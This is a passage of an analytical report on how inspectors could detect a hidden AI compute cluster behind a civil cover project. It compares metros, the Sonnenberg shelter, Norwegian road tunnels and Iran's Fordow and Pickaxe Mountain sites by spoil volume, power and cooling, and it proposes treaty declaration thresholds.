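The cluster could release its heat into the Moskva instead. At a flow of 100 cubic metres a second, the river would warm by about 0.36°C on average and much more near the outfall. Unlike a remote mountain, Moscow also has a network that heats most of its buildings with hot water from central plants, and heat pumps could make the cluster's waste heat hot enough to feed it. In winter this heat would meet only a small share of demand. In summer the network needs heat mainly for taps and showers, and operators shut parts of it down for repairs, so the cluster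 would need another outlet. Fuel records from the heating plants could show whether heat was entering the network from somewhere else.

A large metro project has thousands of workers and many more people living above it, and Moscow's secret line became known partly through them. Svetlana Razina, who led an independent metro union, said in 2008 that managers had once recruited a driver from an ordinary depot for the secret routes. A military unit also ordered repairs to its special trains from the public metro. Ukrainska Pravda quotes a journalist who found that the state had spent 55 million roubles on modernising three bunker lifts and tried to infer the bunkers' depth from the size of the contract. The price is weak evidence of depth, since a lift built to survive a blast costs more than an ordinary one of the same height. The specification would be much better evidence, because it should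 give the distance the lift travels.

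## The Sonnenberg road tunnel: a motorway and a shelter in one excavation

While the Soviet and Chinese governments were fitting military works into their metros, Switzerland openly built a motorway tunnel that doubled as a nuclear shelter. The Sonnenberg tunnel carries the A2 under a hill in Lucerne. When it opened in 1976, Lucerne planned to shelter 20,000 people in it during a nuclear war, about a third of the city's population. Because the shelter was not secret, public records list the extra space, doors, power and air it needed.

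The fullest account is Stadt Luzern's *Redimensionierung, Umnutzung und Rückbau der Grossschutzraumanlage „Sonnenbergtunnel“* (2005), in which the city council asked the city parliament for money to shrink the shelter. In 1964, while engineers were still planning the motorway, the building department suggested using the tunnel for civil defence. The council's consultant thought the tunnel ideal because it would lie under thick rock and need a strong ventilation system anyway. In June 1969, 53.8 per cent of voters approved a net 5.9 million francs for the shelter.

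*Inside Switzerland's largest nuclear bunker* (Bishop, 2016) puts the total cost much higher, at 40 million francs. The two figures are compatible because subsidies covered most of the cost. The council later warned that closing the shelter completely might require the city to repay about 30 million francs to the federal and cantonal governments.

### Tubes, doors and caverns

The tunnel has two 1,550-metre tubes, one for each direction. In a war, the authorities would have stopped the traffic, closed a blast door near each end of both tubes and housed 10,000 people in each tube, in compartments of 64. According to Swissinfo's *Lucerne says goodbye to the Cold War*, each door is 1.5 metres thick, weighs 350 tonnes and could withstand a one-megaton explosion a kilometre away. Reinforced concrete weighs about 2.5 tonnes per cubic metre, so each door would have an area of about 93 square metres,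 enough to cover a two-lane tube with some overlap. The doors slide out of openings in the tunnel wall, and small bypass galleries lead around them.

Two caverns lie side by side near the middle of the tunnel. Each is 50 metres long, 17 metres wide and 20 metres high, with a volume of 17,000 cubic metres. One holds the ventilation centre, which the motorway and the shelter shared. From bottom to top, it contained tanks for fuel and cooling water, air conditioning and emergency generators, fans, switchgear, and filters against poison gas. The other cavern holds a seven-storey building with a command post and an emergency hospital.

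*Sonnenberg bunker is drawing attention due to the war in Ukraine* (Herzog, 2022) reports that the shelter had three diesel engines and enough fuel for two weeks. Electric winches above the motorway could lower beds and toilets into the tubes. A pipe brought cooling water from the river Reuss, and the shelter had its own transformer station in a nearby wood.

Very little of the shelter is visible from outside. Staff enter through a door beside a children's playground and walk down a gallery about 150 metres long. About 65,000 vehicles a day pass below the caverns, and their drivers see none of the plant.

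### The 1987 exercise

The city tested the shelter on a large scale only once, in a 1987 exercise called Ant. The city closed both tubes for a week and tried to set up 10,000 bunks in one of them. Swissinfo's *The forgotten underground world of Swiss bunkers* reports that crews completed only a quarter of the planned work. Trolleys loaded with beds got stuck in the narrow corridors. Staff apparently had no radio contact either, so they ran up and down the tunnels with messages.

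Officially the doors worked, but the shelter's guide, Zora Schelbert, has met several participants who say that one would not close properly. Herzog reports the failure as a fact. The city council's report does not mention it, though it records that the city cut the capacity to 17,000 after the exercise.

By the late 1990s the shelter needed about 10 million francs of repairs, and upkeep cost 250,000 francs a year. A working group recommended giving up the tubes, and in 2005 the city parliament approved 4.99 million francs to convert the seven-storey building into an ordinary public shelter for 2,000 people.

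Lucerne genuinely intended to build a working shelter, but the result could not do what the plans promised. If an inspector finds that a declared shelter is slow to open, short of equipment or too small for its stated capacity, that is therefore only weak evidence of a cover story.

The records also had gaps for innocent reasons. For years the municipal utility did not bill the shelter for electricity, so an inspector would have learned more from meter readings than from bills. The most useful document would have been the agreement the city and the canton made when they divided the caverns. It sets out who owns the rooms and who maintains the equipment, because the federal roads office had insisted on separating the motorway's equipment from the shelter's. A state could forge such an agreement, but the forgery would have to match the rooms an inspector could walk through.

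### Why a cluster could not share the road

The motorway and the shelter could share the same tubes because they would never be in use at the same time. An AI cluster runs day and night, so it would need its own space. The two tubes, each with a floor 8 metres wide, have about 25,000 square metres of floor, more than the reference cluster's 20,000, but a state could use it only by closing the road.

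The only space left is the caverns, which together hold 34,000 cubic metres, or 7 per cent of the reference cluster's volume. The motorway needed part of that for its fans. The seven-storey building has at most 6,000 square metres of floor, and its storeys are less than 3 metres high, compared with 4 metres for each floor of a Lefdal data hall.

Heat distinguishes the two uses more clearly. A resting person gives off about 100 watts, so 20,000 people produce 2 MW. The reference cluster produces 75 times as much. Even allowing generously for lighting, pumps and fans, a shelter for 20,000 people should need only a few megawatts. Large shelters normally have a pipe to a river, a transformer station and backup generators, so, as at Kumchang-ni, the capacity of this equipment matters more than its presence.

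### How much rock a road tunnel produces

A two-lane tube has a cross-section of about 80 square metres, so each kilometre yields 80,000 cubic metres of rock. The reference cluster's 500,000 cubic metres is the volume of a little over 6 kilometres of tube. It would add about 30 per cent to the rock excavated for a single 20-kilometre tube.

Norwegian tunnels support the rule. The trade magazine Tunnels & Tunnelling reports that crews dug 462,000 cubic metres for a 5.74-kilometre tunnel on the E6 road. That is 80,500 cubic metres per kilometre, 9 per cent more than the planned cross-section of 74 square metres implies. The extra is probably lay-bys and *overbreak*, the rock that blasting removes beyond the planned outline. The contractor Implenia gives 1 million cubic metres for almost 11 kilometres of the Eiganes and Hundvåg tunnels, or about 91,000 per kilometre, because some sections are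 much wider.

The best-known long road tunnel needs more care. Tunnels & Tunnelling gives about 2.5 million cubic metres of spoil for the Lærdal tunnel, which is 24.5 kilometres long with a planned cross-section of 56.7 square metres. Those dimensions give only 1.39 million. The difference has an ordinary explanation:

- A separate access tunnel, 2.1 kilometres long and 65 square metres in cross-section, adds 137,000 cubic metres.
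- The contractor reported overbreak of about 10 per cent, which brings the total to about 1.68 million.
- With the usual 50 per cent allowance for broken rock, 1.68 million cubic metres becomes 2.52 million of loose spoil.

The published figure is therefore almost certainly for loose rock. An analyst who read it as solid rock would wrongly find an excess of about 800,000 cubic metres, more than the volume of one and a half reference clusters.

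| Tunnel | Length of tube | Solid rock removed (m³) | Reference cluster as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnenberg, with both caverns | 2 × 1.55 km | 280,000 (estimate) | 180% |
| E6 tunnel near Tromsø | 5.74 km | 462,000 | 108% |
| Eiganes and Hundvåg | almost 11 km | 1 million | 50% |
| Lærdal, with access tunnel | 24.5 km | 1.68 million (estimate) | 30% |
| Rogfast, under construction | 2 × 27 km | 4.3 million (estimate) | 12% |

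The spoil check works better here than at a mine or a large dam, because the host cannot easily exaggerate the length of a road. If the expected volume and the allowance for loose rock are each uncertain by 10 per cent, the combined error is about 14 per cent, and a hidden cluster at Lærdal would have left an excess about twice that. This would justify an inspection but not prove anything. In practice the error would be larger, because Lærdal's builders planned to spread the spoil among road improvements, footpaths along the fjords and landscaping near the access tunnel.

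A planned tunnel in Lucerne shows how a project with no covert excavation can fail the same check. *Lucerne Bypass*, by the lead designer, Lombardi, gives a combined length of 7.6 kilometres for the two tubes and 4.8 million tonnes of spoil and other excavated material. At 2.5 tonnes per cubic metre, that is 1.9 million cubic metres, about three times what two-lane tubes would produce. The surplus of 1.3 million cubic metres would hold more than two reference clusters. It probably comes from wider tubes, open cuts at the portals and work on the adjoining motorway. As at Snowy 2.0, the total is of little use until the host breaks it down by structure.

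### Why a road tunnel is an awkward cover

No government seems to have publicly accused another of using a road tunnel to disguise a separate excavation. The closest rail case is Moscow's single-track metro tunnel, which began as a civilian project. The Engelberg motorway tunnel near Stuttgart, which opened in 1938, is closer to a conversion than a disguise. In 1944 the Nazi authorities closed it to traffic and turned it into a Messerschmitt aircraft factory, where they used slave labour.

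The lack of cases could mean that nobody has tried, or that nobody has been caught. States have good reasons to prefer a different cover, because a road's owner has to tell drivers where it goes. The Norwegian Public Roads Administration publishes Lærdal's length to the metre, and any driver can check it. A mine can end where its owners say the ore runs out, but a road tunnel has to reach the other side of the mountain, so its owner cannot explain a long branch as a change of plan.

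In countries with open courts, opponents also question the official reasons for a tunnel. *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025*, the annual report of the local transport association VCS Luzern, describes its legal challenge to the Lucerne bypass. The court asked for more documents on costs and benefits and on how much traffic the road would generate. An authoritarian state would face less legal scrutiny, but its contractors would still need detailed drawings.

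Low expected traffic is a poor reason to suspect that a tunnel is a cover story. Norway's Lærdal tunnel, the world's longest road tunnel, cost about 130 million dollars, and its designers expected only 1,000 vehicles a day. The government wanted a route between Oslo and Bergen that would stay open in winter without ferries, and it had been building road tunnels in the region for two decades.

Extra digging would also take time. Lærdal's main contractor advanced 130 to 170 metres a week. At that pace, the reference cluster would have added 12 to 16 months of work, compared with about a month at Baihetan. Crews could dig wide halls faster than a narrow tube, or work on more faces at once, but either would need more machines and trucks than the declared tunnel required.

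Once the road is open, it does little to hide a cluster's heat or power use. Lærdal's air-cleaning plant handles about 120 cubic metres of air a second. If warmed by 10°C, that air would carry away about 1.4 MW, less than 1 per cent of the cluster's heat. The tunnel's lights, fans and pumps would use too little power to justify a 150 MW supply. Even the four large fans that supplied air to the diggers from the access tunnel drew at most about 2 MW.

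### Side tunnels and closed roads

An inspector would need to do more than drive through the main tube, because side caverns can be hidden, as they were at Sonnenberg. Equipment, staff and cooling pipes need a way into such caverns, and the inspector should look for it. At Sonnenberg, a niche in the western tube gave access to the caverns, but a cluster's technicians and deliveries could hardly use a motorway lay-by every day, so they would need a separate entrance.

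Long tunnels often have an access tunnel for ordinary reasons. Lærdal's starts in an uninhabited side valley and has a larger cross-section than the main tunnel. Builders used it to reach the middle of the mountain, and it now carries away exhaust fumes. The public has no reason to enter it. An inspector should walk the whole length of such a tunnel and compare its branches with the drawings. Wide spaces inside the main tube are no cause for alarm. Lærdal has three caverns of 30 by 40 metres where trucks can turn round, all visible to drivers.

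Some projects have far more complicated layouts. Rogfast, a 27-kilometre undersea tunnel in western Norway, will include a complete road junction blasted out beneath the island of Kvitsøy, with wide spaces, branches and an extra route to the surface midway along the tunnel. NGI (2026), a Norwegian geotechnical institute, describes its contract to independently check the excavation and rock support. An inspector could use its engineers' records to compare what the contractor dug with the drawings, and a state could not alter those records without the institute's help.

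Inspectors should also return when a finished tunnel closes for repairs. The Norwegian roads authority plans to upgrade the Lærdal tunnel from autumn 2026 until 2030 or 2031, with night closures and blasting. Such work is routine, but in a country under suspicion it would bring back the explosions, spoil trucks and absence of witnesses that ended when the road opened. The upgrade should have its own declared volume of rock, much smaller than the original, so an extra 500,000 cubic metres would be easier to detect than during construction.

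## Fordow and Pickaxe Mountain: disputed civil-defence and workshop claims in Iran

Iran cited protection from attack when it explained a site it had dug into a mountain at Fordow, about 20 kilometres north of Qom. Unlike Lucerne's shelter, which voters approved in a public ballot, the site was secret, and it held an unfinished uranium enrichment plant. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that fissions easily, to a few per cent for power reactors or about 90 per cent for bombs. In 2020, Iran announced an underground workshop at Pickaxe Mountain, near its main enrichment plant at Natanz. Foreign inspectors have examined Fordow many times but have never entered Pickaxe Mountain.

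### Fordow: from contingency centre to enrichment plant

On 21 September 2009 Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, in a letter that it was building a second enrichment plant. In the letter, quoted in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), Iran called it a "pilot" plant for enrichment up to 5 per cent and cited its right to protect nuclear sites through "passive defense systems". This means protection without weapons, such as burying, hardening or dispersing a target. According to *UN nuclear watchdog seeking access to new Iranian fuel enrichment plant* (2009), a United Nations news report, Iran said it would give further details in "an appropriate and due time".

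Four days after the letter, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France publicly revealed the plant and called for an immediate inspection (Iran Watch, *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed*, 2009). Iran may have written because it had learned of the coming disclosure, but the order of events does not prove that.

IAEA inspectors visited on 26 and 27 October, five weeks after the letter. Iran let them into every part of the plant, where they took photographs and environmental samples. They found no centrifuges, the spinning machines that separate the isotopes, but workers had installed the mounting pads, pipes, cables and electrical cabinets. A separate utilities building held transformers and water chillers. The inspectors used these fittings and Iran's design documents to confirm that the plant would hold about 3,000 centrifuges in sixteen linked groups, called *cascades*.

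In a letter of 28 October, Iran said it had set up "contingency centers" for various organisations because of growing threats of attack. It said its atomic energy organisation had asked the Passive Defence Organization, the state body for protecting sites against attack, for one of these centres so that enrichment could continue if Natanz was bombed. According to the letter, the atomic energy organisation received Fordow, already "constructed and prepared", in the second half of 2007, and work on the plant began then.

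| Date | Iran's account | What others reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2004 | No date given for the original centre | Satellite images show construction |
| 2006 | No enrichment plant planned at the site | Images show that work resumed; some IAEA member states say that design of the plant began |
| March 2007 | Iran stops applying the rule on early notice | The IAEA says that the rule still binds Iran |
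| Second half of 2007 | The atomic energy organisation receives the site and starts the plant | Images show that work has continued since 2006 |
| September 2009 | Iran informs the IAEA | Three governments reveal the site |

The satellite images are consistent with Iran's account. They would have shown much the same construction if Iran had begun a general-purpose bunker in 2002 and converted it in 2007. But some member states claimed that engineers started work on the plant in 2006, which contradicts that account. Those states had also given the IAEA detailed information about the plant's design, which matched what the inspectors saw. This makes their date more credible, though a government could obtain accurate drawings and still be wrong about when the engineers started.

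The IAEA asked to interview the project manager and designers and to see the original engineering drawings. A drawing of the cascades dated before mid-2007 would have refuted Iran's account. In its November report, the IAEA wrote that the site's purpose and chronology still needed clarification.

In 2018 Israel seized part of an archive of Iranian nuclear documents, and analysts who studied it concluded that Iran had originally planned Fordow to make weapons-grade uranium. Iran calls the archive a fabrication. If the documents are genuine, civil defence was a cover story from an early stage.

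### The argument from size

When the three leaders revealed the plant, President Barack Obama argued that its size and configuration did not fit a peaceful programme. IAEA figures for Natanz illustrate his reasoning. Natanz produced 924 kilograms of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, in the 346 days up to 30 October 2009, and was feeding 3,936 centrifuges at the end of that period. If the number was similar throughout, Fordow's 3,000 centrifuges, working at the same rate, would have made about 740 kilograms of the gas a year, containing about 500 kilograms of uranium.

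A 1,000 MW power reactor uses roughly 20 tonnes of low-enriched uranium a year. Fordow would have needed about 40 years to make that much, and about 14 years to make a year's fuel for the 360 MW reactor Iran was planning at Darkhovin. Its centrifuges could have turned low-enriched uranium already made at Natanz into enough material for one bomb in about a year. Fordow would therefore have been too small to be of much use for electricity, but large enough for a small weapons programme.

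The argument from Fordow's small size is weaker than it looks, because Natanz could not have fuelled a power reactor in 2009 either. However, Iran planned to make Natanz far bigger, with eight units in the first hall alone. A complete unit there has 18 cascades of 164 machines, so Fordow would have equalled about one unit.

Iran replied that Fordow was not meant to fuel a reactor, but was a reserve to keep enrichment going after an attack. Its size fits that claim reasonably well, since 3,000 centrifuges were about three-quarters of the number running at Natanz at the time and about a third of those installed there.

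According to the IAEA's report, Iran also said that Natanz would assemble Fordow's centrifuges and decontaminate its equipment. This is harder to reconcile with Fordow being a reserve, because an attack that destroyed Natanz would also have ended that support. Fordow could have run for a while on the centrifuges already installed, but centrifuges break, and it would have had no replacements unless Iran had stockpiled them or built another workshop.

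Iran's descriptions of Fordow also varied. Its letter called Fordow a pilot plant, but in Iran Watch's *Statement on Fardoo Nuclear Facility*, the head of the atomic energy organisation called it "semi-industrial". Iran later used the plant to enrich uranium to 20 per cent and then 60 per cent, well above the 5 per cent stated in its letter. A secret military option seems more likely than a civilian reserve, though the plant's size alone would not be enough to show that.

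### When Iran had to declare the plant

A rule called Code 3.1 sets the deadline for states with a safeguards agreement to give the IAEA the design of each nuclear facility. Under the original version, a state could normally wait until 180 days before the facility was due to receive nuclear material. The modified version requires notice as soon as the state decides to build. Iran accepted the modified version in 2003 and stopped applying it in March 2007. The IAEA maintains that a state cannot withdraw from it unilaterally.

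Iran planned to start the plant in 2011. Under the original rule, it did not have to declare the plant until about the middle of 2010, so it could present its September 2009 letter as a voluntary courtesy. Under the modified rule, the letter was about two years late even by Iran's own chronology. The allegation about 2006 matters because Iran was still applying the modified rule that year and would have broken it if it had already decided on the plant.

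The IAEA could therefore find Iran in breach without proving what Fordow was for. It needed only the date Iran gave for its decision to build the plant and the date of its letter to the agency. The Security Council had also ordered Iran to suspend enrichment-related work, and building the plant violated that order.

In the letter of 28 October, as New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* notes, Iran also admitted to an unspecified number of other prepared centres. Iran told the IAEA that it was not building or operating any other undeclared nuclear facility, and the IAEA then asked it to confirm that it had not decided to build one. An empty centre is not a nuclear facility, so Iran could have any number of them and give both assurances truthfully until it assigned one to enrichment.

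### Pickaxe Mountain: an announced workshop

In 2020, after suspected Israeli sabotage wrecked an above-ground centrifuge workshop at Natanz, Iran's nuclear chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, announced an underground replacement nearby. Late that year, crews began digging into Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La, or Pickaxe Mountain, 2 kilometres south of the enrichment plant. Unlike Fordow, the project was public from the start. Its stated purpose is plausible because Iran had just lost a workshop and had reason to expect another attack.

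CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026) lists other facilities Iran might be planning inside: an enrichment plant, or workshops for uranium metal and chemical conversion to replace those destroyed at Isfahan. These purposes are compatible, since a centrifuge assembly hall could be next to an enrichment hall.

Open-source estimates put the halls 80 to 100 metres down, but CSIS warns against trusting them. The estimates are based on the volume of spoil, which is the same whether a tunnel slopes up, slopes down or runs level. A topographic map is a better guide. If the tunnel is level, a hall's depth is the difference in height between the portal and the ground above the hall. A 5 per cent gradient over 400 metres would change that depth by 20 metres, as much as the range of the published estimates, and the analyst would also have to guess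 where under the mountain the hall lies.

The spoil heaps should give a better idea of the size of the complex, but analysts now have to measure them from old images. In 2026 CSIS saw crews flattening the heaps and removing rock. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025), in *Update on Iran’s Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, had already noticed that a heap near the eastern entrances was changing shape, probably because crews were using the rock to cover an extension to a portal. Moving spoil is normal at the end of a dig, but measuring the heaps today would underestimate the excavation.

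CSIS used radar satellites to trace the site's history. Bare desert looks dark in a radar image, while buildings and graded roads reflect the signal brightly, so a comparison of images shows where something new has appeared. CSIS divides the work into three periods:

- From 2020 to April 2024, crews dug tunnels and built roads.
- From April 2024 to January 2026, less changed, apart from some work in late 2025.
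- Since January 2026, the roads have been busier than at any time in the site's history, while the area of freshly exposed soil has shrunk. High-resolution images from July show new concrete at the portals and on the roads.

CSIS concludes that the crews have largely stopped digging and are probably fitting out the interior. Israeli intelligence reportedly told Washington that Iran had moved centrifuges into the mountain in autumn 2025. CSIS can neither confirm nor refute that, but doubts the site can enrich uranium yet, because the images show construction vehicles and little else.

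Analysts also disagree about whether excavation sped up in the months after the June 2025 bombing. CSIS reported that it did. Albright and his colleagues found neither an expansion nor an acceleration, only the late stages of a project begun years earlier. They objected to a Washington Post headline that described increased activity after the strikes, although the newspaper had used their analysis. CSIS's later chronology partly supports them, since it shows the fastest change before April 2024 and after January 2026.

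The wall around Pickaxe Mountain also encloses an older tunnel complex, built in 2007, the year Iran says it assigned Fordow to enrichment. Albright and colleagues report that it lay dormant for more than a decade until Iran began gradually reactivating it around 2020. In August 2025 crews were covering its entrances with concrete slabs and soil. The images do not show whether Iran moved anything valuable into the complex, though a truck left the area on 18 June 2025, four days before American bombers struck Fordow and other sites. A state can therefore dig a tunnel under one explanation and find a use for it a decade later, when observers are no longer looking for excavation.

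### Refusals and air strikes

The IAEA has asked Iran for information about Pickaxe Mountain and access to it, but according to CSIS, Iran has reportedly never replied. In September 2025, President Masoud Pezeshkian said that satellite images could not show what was happening there and that IAEA inspectors should come and look. He was right about the limits of the images, but his government had not let the inspectors in.

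Bombing has made it harder to establish the facts at every disputed site. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but Israel began its air campaign that morning and the inspectors never went. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes an IAEA report of 13 November 2026 in which the agency said it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in the Isfahan tunnels.

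On 22 June 2025 the United States attacked Fordow with twelve of its largest conventional bombs, each weighing 30,000 pounds (13.6 tonnes). CSIS gives the halls' reported depth as at least 80 metres, while such a bomb can reportedly penetrate 60 metres. The aircrews aimed at a ventilation shaft, dropping bombs into the craters left by earlier ones, so that the blast would travel down to the centrifuge hall. Because people and machines need air, any deep site has shafts, which are a weak point and also help analysts locate the halls.

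Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025. In September the two agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. A memorandum in June committed Iran to keeping its nuclear programme as it was, but fighting soon resumed. CSIS saw construction at Pickaxe Mountain continue at a high rate while the memorandum was in force.

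Neither air campaign seems to have hit Pickaxe Mountain. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Trump désigne Pickaxe Mountain comme cible en cas de reprise des frappes* (2026) reports that on 26 November 2026 President Donald Trump named it as the first target if strikes resumed, but said that the United States had seen no real activity there. Sputnik's *Trump Again Does Not Rule Out US Strikes on Pickaxe Mountain* (2026) reports that he had mentioned a "little activity" in September, and that Iran's foreign ministry called the accusation baseless. His remark in November is hard to reconcile with CSIS's images unless he meant nuclear activity.

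Iran has also prepared the site against attack. Between 1 and 22 April crews partly blocked the two eastern portals with earth, according to an analysis by Albright's institute, summarised in Iran International's *Iran tells vessels Strait of Hormuz ports ready to provide maritime services* (2026). The western portals remained open. Blocked entrances would have hindered regular production, so they are mild evidence that no plant was running at the time.

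As of November 2026, the IAEA had not entered any of the bombed sites since June 2025. Its head, Rafael Grossi, told the agency's board that its only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr nuclear power station (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Satellites can still watch the other sites, but according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), the agency cannot confirm the purpose of the activity it sees at Fordow and Natanz without entering them.

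Iran argues that normal inspections are legally untenable while it is under threat. Its security concern is real, as Libya's was at Tarhunah, because a visit could help an attacker. The IAEA answered that a state may not make its obligations conditional on the removal of threats. Iran's conduct at Bushehr also weakens its argument. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records attacks on the site in March and April 2026, which damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor, and an inspection there in the first days of June. Danger to inspectors therefore cannot be the whole reason Iran kept them out of the tunnels, although a visit to Bushehr, a well-known surface plant, gives away little.

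### Why civil defence is the hardest cover to test

An inspector can check whether a mine produces ore, a hydropower station delivers electricity or a road tunnel comes out on the other side. A shelter has no peacetime output to compare with the excavation. Most of the features that make an underground site suspicious are also features a shelter should have.

| What an outsider notices | How civil defence explains it | What could still contradict it |
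|---|---|---|
| Great depth, blast doors, bent entrance tunnels | They protect against bombs | Almost nothing |
| Fences and guards | The site is for officials or valuable stores | A claim that it is a public shelter |
| Little traffic and no product | The site is for emergencies | Daily shifts of technicians |
| Transformers, chillers and air shafts | Occupants need light, cooling and air | Capacity far above what they need |
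| Secrecy and refused visits | Details would help an attacker | A duty to declare the site or admit inspectors |

The strikes on Iran have made the civil-defence explanation more convincing. In 2009 Iran said it was preparing for an attack on Natanz, and the site was attacked in 2025. Any country that expects bombing has an honest reason to put ordinary factories, archives and command posts underground and to say little about them. North Korea did so long before American inspectors visited its empty tunnels at Kumchang-ni.

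Fordow is 20 kilometres from Qom, four hours on foot or 20 minutes by bus at 60 kilometres an hour, which is too far for residents to reach in time after most air-raid warnings. A public shelter for Qom would therefore have been an implausible explanation for the site. Iran instead described it as a refuge for organisations, which does not need residents nearby.

An inspector can ask which organisation would move in, how many people it would bring and what they would do there. The answers should match the bunks, kitchens, toilets and water tanks. An ordinary emergency office also needs occasional maintenance and a few exercises, which leave records. A lack of exercises is only weak evidence against such a use, because Lucerne tested its shelter on a large scale just once. Fordow's centrifuge pads would have been strong evidence that it was not an emergency office, but only people inside could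 see them.

Estimating power demand would have done little to reveal Fordow's purpose. Even at a generous 500 watts for each of its 3,000 centrifuges, including cooling, the plant would have used 1.5 MW, which is reasonable for a large bunker. An analyst who saw only the transformers could have concluded that they supplied a shelter.

The reference cluster would use a hundred times as much, which no plausible number of occupants could explain. The host's best alternative story would be that the bunker protects government computers, which would account for the racks, the cooling pipes and the guards. Tencent reportedly built its tunnels at Gui'an to civil air defence standards. The scale would be much harder to explain, because Norway's national supercomputer draws about one seven-hundredth of the cluster's power.

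A bunker without a large power line, a source of cooling water or its own power plant could not be running a cluster, whatever its size. But the host could add these later, and Albright's account of the 2007 tunnels suggests that inspectors might have to watch an empty site for more than a decade.

### What an early-declaration duty can and cannot do

A duty to declare designs early avoids the dispute about purpose. If a treaty requires a state to declare a site when it decides to build, an undeclared site is a violation once inspectors establish what it is and when the work began. The state can't excuse the violation by saying it feared an attack, because that fear explains building a plant underground but not failing to tell the inspectorate.

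The usefulness of the duty depends on when notice is due. Under a rule like the original Code 3.1, a state would have to give notice 180 days before the first chips arrived. If it fitted out its halls in nine months, the fastest pace at Lefdal, that would be about three months into the fit-out and after all the digging. Under the modified rule, it would have to give notice before the digging and the fit-out. Inspectors could then see the bare halls, return when the pipes and cables were going in, and compare each stage with the drawings, as they did at Fordow.

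Such a duty covers only what the treaty defines as a declarable site, and Iran's cases show two gaps. The first is that a state can convert a site after digging it. A state that digs a bunker for civil defence owes no notice until it decides to put a declarable facility inside, and only the state knows when it makes that decision. The dispute over 2006 and 2007 was about when Iran made it.

The other gap concerns workshops. A hall where technicians only assemble centrifuges contains no uranium, so it is not normally a nuclear facility under the basic safeguards agreement. If Pickaxe Mountain is the workshop Iran announced in 2020, Code 3.1 probably doesn't require Iran to submit its design. The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives the IAEA wider access, does cover centrifuge assembly, but Iran stopped applying it in February 2021. That month the IAEA also lost access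 to Iran's existing centrifuge workshops. Whether or not Pickaxe Mountain is a workshop, Iran has described it as the kind of place where the IAEA now has the weakest rights.

A treaty on AI could reduce both gaps by basing the duty to declare on a site's physical features instead of its purpose. It might require parties to declare every new underground space above, say, 50,000 cubic metres, and every underground site with a power supply above 10 MW. The volume threshold is a tenth of the reference cluster's excavation, and satellites reliably reveal surface data centres above 10 MW. Parties would then have to declare a civil-defence bunker even while it was empty, and give a new notice of any later increase in its power supply.

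States would resist because such a list would show an enemy where their command bunkers are. They might accept a list that the inspectorate keeps sealed, opening an entry only when a party demands a challenge inspection. Iran's experience will make that harder to negotiate. It gave the IAEA the design of Fordow in 2009, and sixteen years later American bombers precisely hit the ventilation shaft. CSIS thinks the attackers may have had blueprints. Nothing public shows that any blueprints came from the IAEA, but a government deciding whether to declare a bunker would have to consider the possibility.

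## The features that would give away a hidden AI cluster

Until states agree to declare underground space by its size, an inspector must start with the visible features of a project and ask whether its stated purpose explains them. Size alone rarely settles the question. General Eugene Habiger, who commanded America's nuclear forces, estimated in the 1990s that Mount Yamantau had "millions of square feet" available underground, which is at least nine times the floor space of the reference cluster. Lewis quotes him as saying, "We don't have a clue as to what they're doing there."

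The table shows which features of a hidden cluster each kind of project would explain. In the last column, "yes" means a genuine project delivers something outsiders can count.

| Project | Volume | Cavern shape | Spoil and ore | Power | Cooling | Guards | Visible civilian output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | Yes, if large | Yes in thick deposits, no in thin seams | Yes, if the ore is real | Partly, in proportion to tonnage | Partly, at a mill or smelter | Yes, for explosives or precious metals | Yes: ore |
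| Hydropower station | Yes | Yes, near the turbines | Yes | Yes for heavy lines, no for a constant draw | Yes, while water flows | Yes | Yes: electricity |
| Metro | Yes across a city, no at one station | Partly: station halls | Yes across a city, no at one shaft | Partly: many small supplies, low at night | No, at this scale | Partly | Yes: passengers |
| Road tunnel | Only if very long | Partly: lay-bys and fan rooms | Only if very long | No | No | No | Yes: traffic |
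| Civil-defence shelter | Only if very large | Yes | Partly: spoil but no ore | No, above a few megawatts | No, above a few megawatts | Yes | No |

As a cover story, a road tunnel explains the fewest of a cluster's features, and a hydropower station or a large mine explains the most. The shape of the cavern helped to rule out a reactor at Kumchang-ni, but it is a weak test for servers. Security is informative only if the cover project would not normally have it. The air defences at Rabta were suspicious because Libya did not protect ordinary factories that way, whereas a fence around a dam is normal. Power and cooling are the hardest features to explain, and a cluster needs both.

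### Comparing the spoil with the design

To check for undeclared excavation, an inspector measures the spoil heap, converts that volume to solid rock and subtracts the volume in the declared design. The difference is useful only if it is well above the measurement error. With the 14 per cent error assumed for road tunnels, the reference cluster's 500,000 cubic metres would be twice the error at a project of 1.8 million cubic metres. At Baihetan, the error would equal the excavated volume of seven clusters.

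At large projects, the inspector should compare the volume of each spoil heap with that of the tunnels it came from, as with the shafts of a metro. Contractors often bill by the cubic metre, so their invoices provide a second figure for the volume excavated. The host could falsify both figures, but they would have to match the number of trucks, the explosives used and the wages paid.

Boring machines could provide even better records. Happer and colleagues remarked that a navigation device hidden on a boring machine would reveal more about a site's size and shape than any method they had reviewed. They had espionage in mind, but modern machines already track their position to stay on course, and a treaty could require the host to hand over those logs. Drill-and-blast crews have no such logs, but their surveyors measure the tunnel's outline after each advance.

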